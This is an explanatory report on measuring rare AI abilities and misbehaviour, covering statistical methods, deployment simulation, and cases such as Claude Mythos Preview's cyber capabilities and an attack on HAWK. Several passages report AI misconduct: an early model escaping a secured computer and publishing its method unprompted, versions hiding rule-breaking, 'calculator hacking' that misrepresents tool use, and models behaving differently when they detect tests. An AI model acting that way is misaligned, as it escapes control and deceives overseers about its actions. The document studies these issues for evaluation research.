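Automated discovery can add abilities to a list, but it can't show that the list is complete. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the harder problem of proving that a model lacks an ability without testing it on every possible input. Inventing more tasks doesn't solve this problem, because failing to find an ability may only mean that no one proposed the right task.

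### Do the labels match what models learn?

The main objection to skill profiles is that they cover only the skills a person or model has listed. A listed skill also may not match the units in which models learn, and two skills with different names could depend on the same unit.

Arda and colleagues provide some evidence that the labels are partly arbitrary. When they showed the labelling model a question's solution as well as its text, the wording of the labels overlapped by only 37% with labels based on the text alone, compared with 73% between two runs based on the text alone. Dividing the questions into 50 skills predicted models' answers about as well as dividing the same questions into 500, so the results don't show which division is closer to what models learn.

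Labels also don't show how skills combine. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a model must have every skill listed for a question to answer it correctly. This assumption fits one question studied by Arda and colleagues fairly well, where 74% of models with both skills answered correctly, compared with 33% and 22% of models with only one. On another question, 97% of models with just the first skill answered correctly, so the second label was apparently unnecessary.

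A skill missing from the data is a more serious problem. The researchers refitted their method without IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow exact instructions and includes 13 skills found in no other benchmark in the data. They then used the profiles to choose a model for each IFEval question. The chosen models answered 41% correctly, compared with 44% for choosing at random and 73% for always using the strongest model.

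The data can also determine the groups. POLCA, for example, groups tokens by how their losses change during training, without a list of skills. Other methods look for patterns in which models get which questions right. IRTNet describes each model with hundreds of unnamed numbers. In the comparison by Arda and colleagues, it predicted answers to new questions somewhat better than named skills did (AUC 0.75 versus 0.72), so the unnamed numbers may capture differences that the named skills miss.

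These numbers are hard to track from one model to the next. The simplest methods of this kind multiply a model's numbers by a question's numbers and base each prediction on the sum. Rotating both sets of numbers in the same way leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't determine which version is right. When the researchers fitted IRTNet again from a different starting point, the new numbers had almost no correlation with the old ones. Even after the best possible rotation, the average correlation was between 0.10 and 0.43, compared with 0.96 for the named skills.

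Groups found in the data can also change when researchers add new models. The *ADELE technical blog* therefore argues for defining a moderate number of basic abilities in advance, on the assumption that all cognitive tasks draw on them. This makes results comparable over time but brings back the risk of omitting a skill. Methods that group test results can also miss skills, because they can't find one that no question requires or that no model has yet.

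An evaluator could combine both approaches by tracking a fixed list of skills and also looking for questions on which a new model does much better than its profile predicts. If those questions have something in common, it might be a skill missing from the list.

Another option is to test complete applications, since people usually care whether a model can do a whole job. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) tested models on tasks such as moving a company's database from one system to another. Of 216 converted pieces checked against a real database, 108 were demonstrably correct. Such tests don't require a theory of which skills the job needs, but their results may not carry over to other settings. One configuration change raised a system's accuracy at recognizing what users wanted by 4.6 points in one deployment and lowered it by 3.4 in another.

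## How can an ability that rarely shows itself be measured?

An ability that rarely shows up in a model's output usually scores zero in a skill profile. If it works once in a thousand attempts, 200 independent attempts have an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of all failing, while a million would produce about 1,000 successes. Evaluators can calculate how high the success rate could still be after a zero score, split a task into easier parts, or estimate the small probability indirectly. Most of the indirect methods come from research on rare misbehaviour, and not all of them work for rare abilities.

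### What does a run of failures rule out?

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So after *n* attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 failures the bound is 1.5%, which would still allow 15,000 successes in a million attempts. An evaluator needs 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to one in a thousand, and three million to lower it to one in a million.

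*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini with anti-scheming training showed no case of a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 attempts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 930.

Estimating a success rate takes many more attempts than bounding it. The relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of successes, so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 successes. If the ability works once in a thousand attempts, that requires about 100,000 attempts. The result also holds only for attempts made in the same way. A better prompt or better tools would change the success rate, and the old bound would no longer apply.

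### When do many attempts matter?

Evaluators usually express the effect of repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.001, pass@k is 9.5% for 100 tries, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Since nobody knows *p*, evaluators make *m* attempts, count the *c* successes, and calculate what share of all possible sets of *k* attempts would contain at least one success:

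1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *m*. One success in 200 attempts gives an estimated pass@50 of 25%. With no successes, the estimate is zero for every *k*, so the formula can't detect an ability that didn't appear in any of the attempts.

A high pass@k is useful to someone who can cheaply recognize a success. A program can check a formal proof in seconds, and an attack on a test server either works or doesn't. But if a checking program wrongly accepts a share *f* of the failures, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

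p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001 and the checker wrongly accepts a fraction *f* = 1% of failed attempts, only about 9% of the accepted attempts are real successes. Checking a recipe for a dangerous chemical might take days in a laboratory, so a thousand candidate recipes would be of little use.

Making many attempts can also help without any checking if failures don't harm the user. A scammer who sends a different message to each of a million people doesn't need to know in advance which ones will work. An intruder's failed attempt, however, may alert the defenders. If each failure has a chance *d* of ending the campaign, the same formula with *d* in place of *f* gives the chance of succeeding before that happens. With *p* = 0.001, this chance is 9% if defenders notice one failure in a hundred and 91% if they notice one in ten thousand.

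On tasks with several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress a failure erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass *k* milestones in order, each with a small success probability *p*. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing within *B* milestone attempts is about B × pᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. With four milestones, *p* = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the chance is about one in 10 billion if the agent starts over after each failure and about four in a million if it keeps its progress.

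The researchers applied this to a published evaluation in which two early Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Suppose an evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing all four during a campaign of repeated attempts is at most 1%. If each failure erases all progress, the forty failures are enough evidence to support that limit for a campaign of at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only ten. Both figures assume that a model is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than when evaluators start it at that milestone, which the evaluation didn't test.

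### One success in five, or five out of five?

For uses that need every attempt to succeed, the measure is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts work. For a single task with success probability *p*, this is pᵏ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass@k as an optimistic bound on a model's capabilities and pass^k as a pessimistic one. The average success rate isn't enough to calculate either. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, it doesn't show how success probabilities vary across tasks. The two invented models below have the same average.

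| | Success rate on each question | Average | At least one of five tries | All five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% on every question | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Model Y | 100% on half, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real models differ in the same way when users word their questions differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, used a language model to reword benchmark questions and kept the versions that other models judged equivalent. A question's accessibility is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly, and the values for all the questions together form the model's accessibility profile. If *A* is a question's accessibility, the two measures are averages over all questions:

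Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Reliable@k = average of Aᵏ

Access@5 is the chance that at least one of five random wordings works, and Reliable@5 is the chance that all five do.

Among 118 pairs of models with average accessibility within two points, Reliable@5 and Access@5 ranked the models in opposite orders 53% of the time. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points better on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points worse on Access@5.

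Some of these reversals follow from arithmetic, because Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average. If two models have the same average, whichever is better on one measure must be worse on the other. Most reversals were also small, and the models differed by more than two points on both measures in only 11 of the 118 pairs. Still, a buyer choosing a model to answer customers and an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities could reasonably rank the same two models differently.

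In a smaller experiment from the same study, four models were more likely to succeed at least once in five attempts when the wording of the prompt varied than when it stayed the same. The difference ranged from 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and was statistically significant in 11 of 12 cases. Evaluators who repeat a single prompt will therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do. But the study used a median of seven to ten wordings per question, too few to measure abilities that appear once in a thousand attempts.

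### Rare abilities and rare misbehaviour

Few methods try to measure a rare ability directly. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested two that researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed. In the milestone method, evaluators start the model at each step of a task as if it had completed the earlier ones, then multiply the success rates:

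P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × …

If a task has four steps and the model passes each one 10% of the time, it completes the task once in 10,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who ran the whole task 400 times would have a 96% chance of seeing no successes. If the evaluator instead ran each step 100 times, they would see about ten successes per step. That is enough to estimate the task's success rate, by multiplying the four step rates, with a typical error of about 60%.

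Højmark and colleagues compared such estimates with the real success rates of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on tasks where success was common enough to measure directly. The estimates were good when the researchers counted only runs that passed every milestone in order. When they counted every correct final answer, the estimates were too low, and for seven of ten tasks the true rate was outside the 97.5% interval. The models sometimes reached the answer by a route that the milestones didn't include, so the method can underestimate a dangerous ability, which is worse than overestimating it.

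In the other method, the model suggests several possible next actions and a human expert picks the first useful one, starting with those to which the model assigns the highest probability. Picking the *i*-th suggestion multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is one half when the expert accepts the first suggestion and smaller otherwise, so the estimate for a ten-step task is at most 1 in 1,024, even if the model needs no help. The estimates were consistently too low and had little correlation with the true rates.

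Most other methods estimate how often a model does something undesirable. A model that explains how to make a poison once in 10,000 requests probably has the knowledge already, and the rare event is a failure to refuse. A model that writes a working attack program once in 10,000 attempts may instead be at the limit of its ability. The same mathematics applies to both, but the relevant inputs differ. Evaluators measuring misbehaviour in ordinary use want an average over what people really ask. That average could greatly underestimate a dangerous ability, because somebody will look for the best prompt and tools.

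### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if every answer so far has been harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. An evaluator who measures it for 1,000 prompts can compare them even if they have all produced only harmless answers, and can study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

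Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that for large *n*

−ln Q(n) ≈ A / n^β

The evaluator fits the constants *A* and *β* to the ten highest values, then extrapolates. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. That theory also allows other shapes, so whether this one fits has to be checked against data.

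In an example with invented numbers, −ln Q is 8 for the top prompt in 100 (a probability of 0.03%) and 4 for the top prompt in 1,000 (1.8%). If this halving continues with each tenfold increase in *n*, −ln Q will be 2 for the top prompt in 10,000 (14%) and 1 for the top prompt in 100,000 (37%). The evaluator can therefore forecast that the best of 100,000 prompts will work more than one time in three, without having seen a prompt that works even one time in fifty.

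The researchers tested this method by asking several Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large, although all the probabilities were small. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts rather than using only the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

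Danger can also come from many prompts that each carry a tiny risk. If elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 500,000 prompts and a one-in-a-million chance for each, this comes to 39%, even though no single prompt is dangerous.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing correct instructions, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without generating any answers. That shortcut won't work for most abilities, because a working program or a correct proof can take many forms. Evaluators would have to sample many answers to each prompt and grade them. In a smaller experiment of this kind, the method predicted whether the best prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts, and it was right 75% of the time.

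### Sampling where the event is common

Evaluators can also deliberately choose inputs that make a rare event more likely and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. If inputs normally occur with probability p(x) and the evaluator draws them with probability q(x), each occurrence of the event counts as p(x)/q(x) of an occurrence:

P(event) = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, otherwise 0]

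Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in a million inputs, and never fails on any other. If an evaluator samples so that this kind makes up one in ten test inputs, about 100 of 1,000 draws will be failures. To correct for the oversampling, the evaluator weights each failure by the input's original frequency divided by its test frequency, which is 0.00001. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Without the weights, the evaluator would know that the model can fail but not how often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

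Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small language models would output a particular next token when given random inputs, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

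Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find any input that causes the event. It records the model's internal activity just before the choice of token, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 records, it could in principle make 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider it promising, because some events are almost impossible to trigger on purpose even though their probability is easy to work out. The experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs made of independently chosen tokens, a much simpler setting than an agent carrying out a plan.

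Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. Failures were concentrated on a few values. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their program samples versions of a problem, shifts the sampling toward values that appeared in failures, and repeats this ten times before making the final estimate.

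This reduced the number of test questions needed by a factor of 156 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. On other problems the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and sometimes there was almost none because the failures were too spread out. Two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time failed at rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same problem, a difference that an ordinary benchmark score would hide.

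An evaluator could use the same program to look for rare successes instead of rare failures, but the program adjusts its sampling only after a round that contains at least one success. A graded measure avoids this problem. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used answer length to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. Their program sends 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 that produced the longest answers, makes small changes to those prompts, and repeats. The probability of the extreme event is then a product of larger probabilities, as in the milestone method.

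For Claude Sonnet 4.6, successive levels were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, each reached by a tenth of the prompts from the previous level. Of the last group, 23% produced answers of at least 6,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about one in 4,300. This took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with that many prompts would probably have found one such answer or none. For an ability, the levels could be degrees of partial success, but the method would then work only if prompts that produce partial successes are also more likely to lead to complete ones.

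Reichherzer and colleagues change the model instead of the prompts. They compare a model before and after safety training, then reverse the effect of that training and push further in the same direction until the misbehaviour becomes common. They use about 1,000 graded answers at that point to calculate the rate of misbehaviour and how quickly it is changing, then extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates as low as about one in 100,000. The method suits misbehaviour that training has suppressed, but it doesn't work for an ability that neither version of the model has.

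### Simulating deployment

All these methods need someone to specify the event in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method, deployment simulation, that also looks for problems nobody has specified. The researchers take random conversations between real users and an existing model, remove personal information, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next reply. Other models then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. The researchers use the share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur in real use, and can check the forecast after release.

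A model is also less likely to recognize the simulated conversations as tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort the result.

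The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing would change, partly because many rates stayed about the same.

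The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. The team estimates that without such differences, its largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

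Simulation can easily miss very rare behaviour because it is still ordinary sampling. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing an example. If a million conversations contain none, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 3,000 cases in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

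### Where tail estimates fail

An estimate can be precise for the prompts tested but not apply to the prompts a model receives in real use. Eshra and colleagues used 40-token prompts chosen with the help of another language model. These were odd enough that a safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers built the prompts with a different model, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They present the numbers as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in real use. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts will resemble the ones in their sample, but attackers change their prompts when they learn what works.

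Prompts outside the sample may also follow a different pattern. If one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that always works, a sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including it. If the sample misses it, the ten highest values will come from ordinary prompts, and a curve fitted to them could be far too low. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, so forecasts for billions of prompts rely on the same pattern continuing much further.

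New abilities create a similar problem for deployment simulation. People rarely ask a model to do something they know it can't do, so conversations with an old model may contain few requests that would reveal what a new one can do. Williams and colleagues warn that they haven't shown the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Grading errors matter more as the behaviour being measured becomes rarer. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the behaviour occurs once in a million, about 99 of every 100 flagged answers will be false alarms. People can recheck the flagged answers, but they can't reread a million others to find cases the grader missed. Some kinds of deception are also hard to recognize without seeing the model's reasoning, which outside evaluators usually can't see.

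Some rare abilities are easier to grade than rare misbehaviour, because a test server or a proof checker can check each attempt reliably and with little effort. Such a check also makes an ability more useful to someone willing to try thousands of times. Evaluators can therefore make many attempts at some of the abilities for which a low success rate is least reassuring.

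## Have averages missed abilities that mattered?

Most of the evidence so far comes from theory, small experiments and invented examples. Real cases are a harder test of whether averages can hide important abilities. For each case, it helps to know what loss or a capability index showed beforehand, whether anyone had a test for the specific ability, and who noticed it and when.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

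An early, harmless case is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 models that OpenAI described in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the models' accuracy on this task with their loss, which fell smoothly as the models grew. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

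Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.076 in the same year, which implies that going from 13 to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 18%. Nobody could have inferred a tenfold improvement at addition from that figure. Ganguli and colleagues compare performance on single tasks to daily weather, which varies more than seasonal averages.

OpenAI discovered the ability because it gave the models a short list of addition problems. It is less clear how sudden the gain was. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing scoring can create such jumps, and Quanta Magazine illustrates their argument with three-digit addition. If each digit of the answer were an independent step, the chain formula would put the reliability per digit at 43% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 93% for the largest, a much gentler rise. There was also no GPT-3 model between those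 two sizes. But even if the underlying improvement was gradual, the loss didn't show whether a model could add.

Ganguli and colleagues also warn that some abilities stay unknown until someone happens to enter a prompt that calls for them. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

### Claude Mythos Preview and cybersecurity

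The main recent case, Claude Mythos Preview, has much larger consequences. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but limited access to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the announcement, Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

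A general index did show a jump. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports scores on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, which combines hundreds of benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its recent ones. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where the first line ended. The uncertainty was large, partly because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for the new model.

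*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the general index rose more in two months than it would have in eight on the previous trend. That trend was about 13.6 points a year, according to an Anthropic figure quoted in a discussion of the article, so eight months' progress is roughly nine points. The same figure shows a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, back within the trend's error bars.

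Better security skills alone could hardly have raised the index by nine points, since a large gain on one of 20 benchmarks added only about one point in the earlier example. Mythos Preview had improved at many things at once, as models usually do. The index therefore showed the jump, but it couldn't show that the most consequential change was in cybersecurity.

The notice also came late, because developers can calculate an index only after they have built and tested a model. Anthropic did see earlier signs, during training, that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Before making an early version widely available to its staff on 24 February, it held a 24-hour safety review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic found the leap in security skills through its own testing, before the April announcement.

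### Security tests that were too easy

Tests of specific abilities existed, but several could no longer distinguish between the best models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of security puzzles, on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6.

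*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the model, no public test of building exploits was hard enough to measure it. Two harder tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, appeared within weeks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already had a more demanding test, a simulated company network that takes a human expert an estimated 20 hours to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack.

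| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Did the test exist before the announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: share of known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% | Yes |
| AISI network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | Yes |
| AISI network: complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| ExploitGym: working exploits, out of 898 flaws | 15 | 157 | No |
| ExploitBench: exploits giving full control, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 21 | No |

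Mythos Preview scored about a quarter higher than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym but built ten times as many working exploits on ExploitGym. Epoch AI found that the older, nearly saturated tests had hidden much of Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the new tests included, Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

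The specialized index made eight months' progress in two, which put it about six months ahead of schedule, much like the general index. This rough comparison suggests that the general index tracked the average gain in security fairly well, but it was a poor guide to progress in building exploits that take full control of a program, where the count rose from none to 21.

The previous model had shown a faint sign of this ability. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. If its true success rate was two in 300, an evaluator who made 100 attempts would have had about an even chance of seeing no successes. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a secondary account, gives success rates of 1% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, so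 the higher figure doesn't mean that it could exploit 72% of them. It still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test.

AISI had also been tracking cybersecurity separately for years. One of its measures is how long human experts need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of this measure's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Tracking cybersecurity separately had therefore shown that progress was fast and speeding up, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

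AISI can't say by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of its longest tasks on every attempt. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the first version. It also succeeded three times on a second network that the first version had never completed. Neither network had active defenders, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty, so these results don't show whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

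### Was the ability to find flaws already there?

The evidence of a sudden gain is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them, which is a different skill. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations reported publicly, and the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so much of the rise could come from more searching rather than greater skill.

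Earlier models may already have been good at finding security flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognizing a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

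Epoch AI knows of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code where scores can still rise. Without one, it's hard to tell how much of the ability was new in April and how much had been available for months to anyone willing to pay for a large search. If most of it was available earlier, that earlier ability would be a better example of one that was missed than the jump that made the news.

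Averages missed some of the model's behaviour too. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-behaved model so far by nearly all of the company's measures. Yet earlier versions occasionally acted recklessly during internal testing and use. When a tester asked one version to escape from a secured computer, it escaped and then posted details of its method on public websites unprompted. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic says it didn't know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to its staff, because its automated audits were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers.

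### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving that a message is authentic. HAWK's designers intended it to resist quantum computers. They include researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. An existing model found the attack, so no rise in an index could have signalled the discovery.

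Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude, working mostly on its own, found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key length. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and no real system used HAWK. Doubling the key length would restore the lost security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

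The independent cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the attack as very meaningful, even though it extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. Anyone can check the attack by running it for a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. Unless Anthropic used a newer version of the model than the one it announced in April, the model had already had the ability for about two months or more. Its loss and index score hadn't changed in that time, and the ability was discovered because someone spent $100,000 looking.

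Existing tests would not have revealed this ability. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) used mostly classical ciphers and codes, such as the Caesar cipher and Morse code, which don't test whether a model can find a weakness in a modern signature scheme. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which models including GPT-4 unscrambled 77% of simple ciphers, so Anthropic exaggerates when it writes that a year earlier models couldn't break even the most basic ones.

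Anthropic and several universities released a more realistic test, *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), together with the attack. Most of its 191 tasks are based on schemes that entered public standards competitions. Researchers already knew a practical attack for 49 of the schemes, and five recent models each broke between 32 and 42 of these. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had the weakest result. Some successes may have come from remembering published attacks, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that many used different attacks or new variants. Models from several companies had therefore become considerably skilled at breaking real schemes before anyone measured that skill systematically.

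The way a tester prompts a model can also hide this skill. Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the world's data. Claude at first found nothing and argued that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then sent it a few short messages urging it to look for new ideas, and within days it had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a score of zero. The attack is far too slow to use and doesn't affect the full cipher.

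### High test scores and laboratory biology

A test score can also overstate the ability that matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices written and computer-based problems from eight sets of tests. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the assisted novices.

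One of the eight was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical laboratory problems. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test. That result alone does not show that the model would make a novice competent in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the best language models of mid-2025. The participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete five tasks without instruction, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced the results. The main measure was how many participants completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them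 (6.6%).

Both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference in model strength doesn't explain the contrast. However, the trial could have missed a real benefit. So few people finished that it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the cell culture task, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers monitored.

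Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The top of that range is slightly below the bottom of the range for written problems. The gap between the two multipliers is large, though they are only roughly comparable because one is for accuracy on questions and the other is for success at laboratory tasks.

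The written tests cover only part of what laboratory work requires. A novice also needs steady hands, clean technique and enough background to notice when a model's answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because videos can show what to do. If success requires all of these skills, better knowledge alone may not raise the completion rate much.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a similar distinction, describing the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a complete act of misuse. Experts scored only 21.1% on the test's text-only questions. Many of them could presumably do laboratory work that the novices failed at, so a high score is not the same as practical competence.

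The trial is also a poor guide to current models, which are much stronger. In its system card for Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic judges that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological or chemical weapons.

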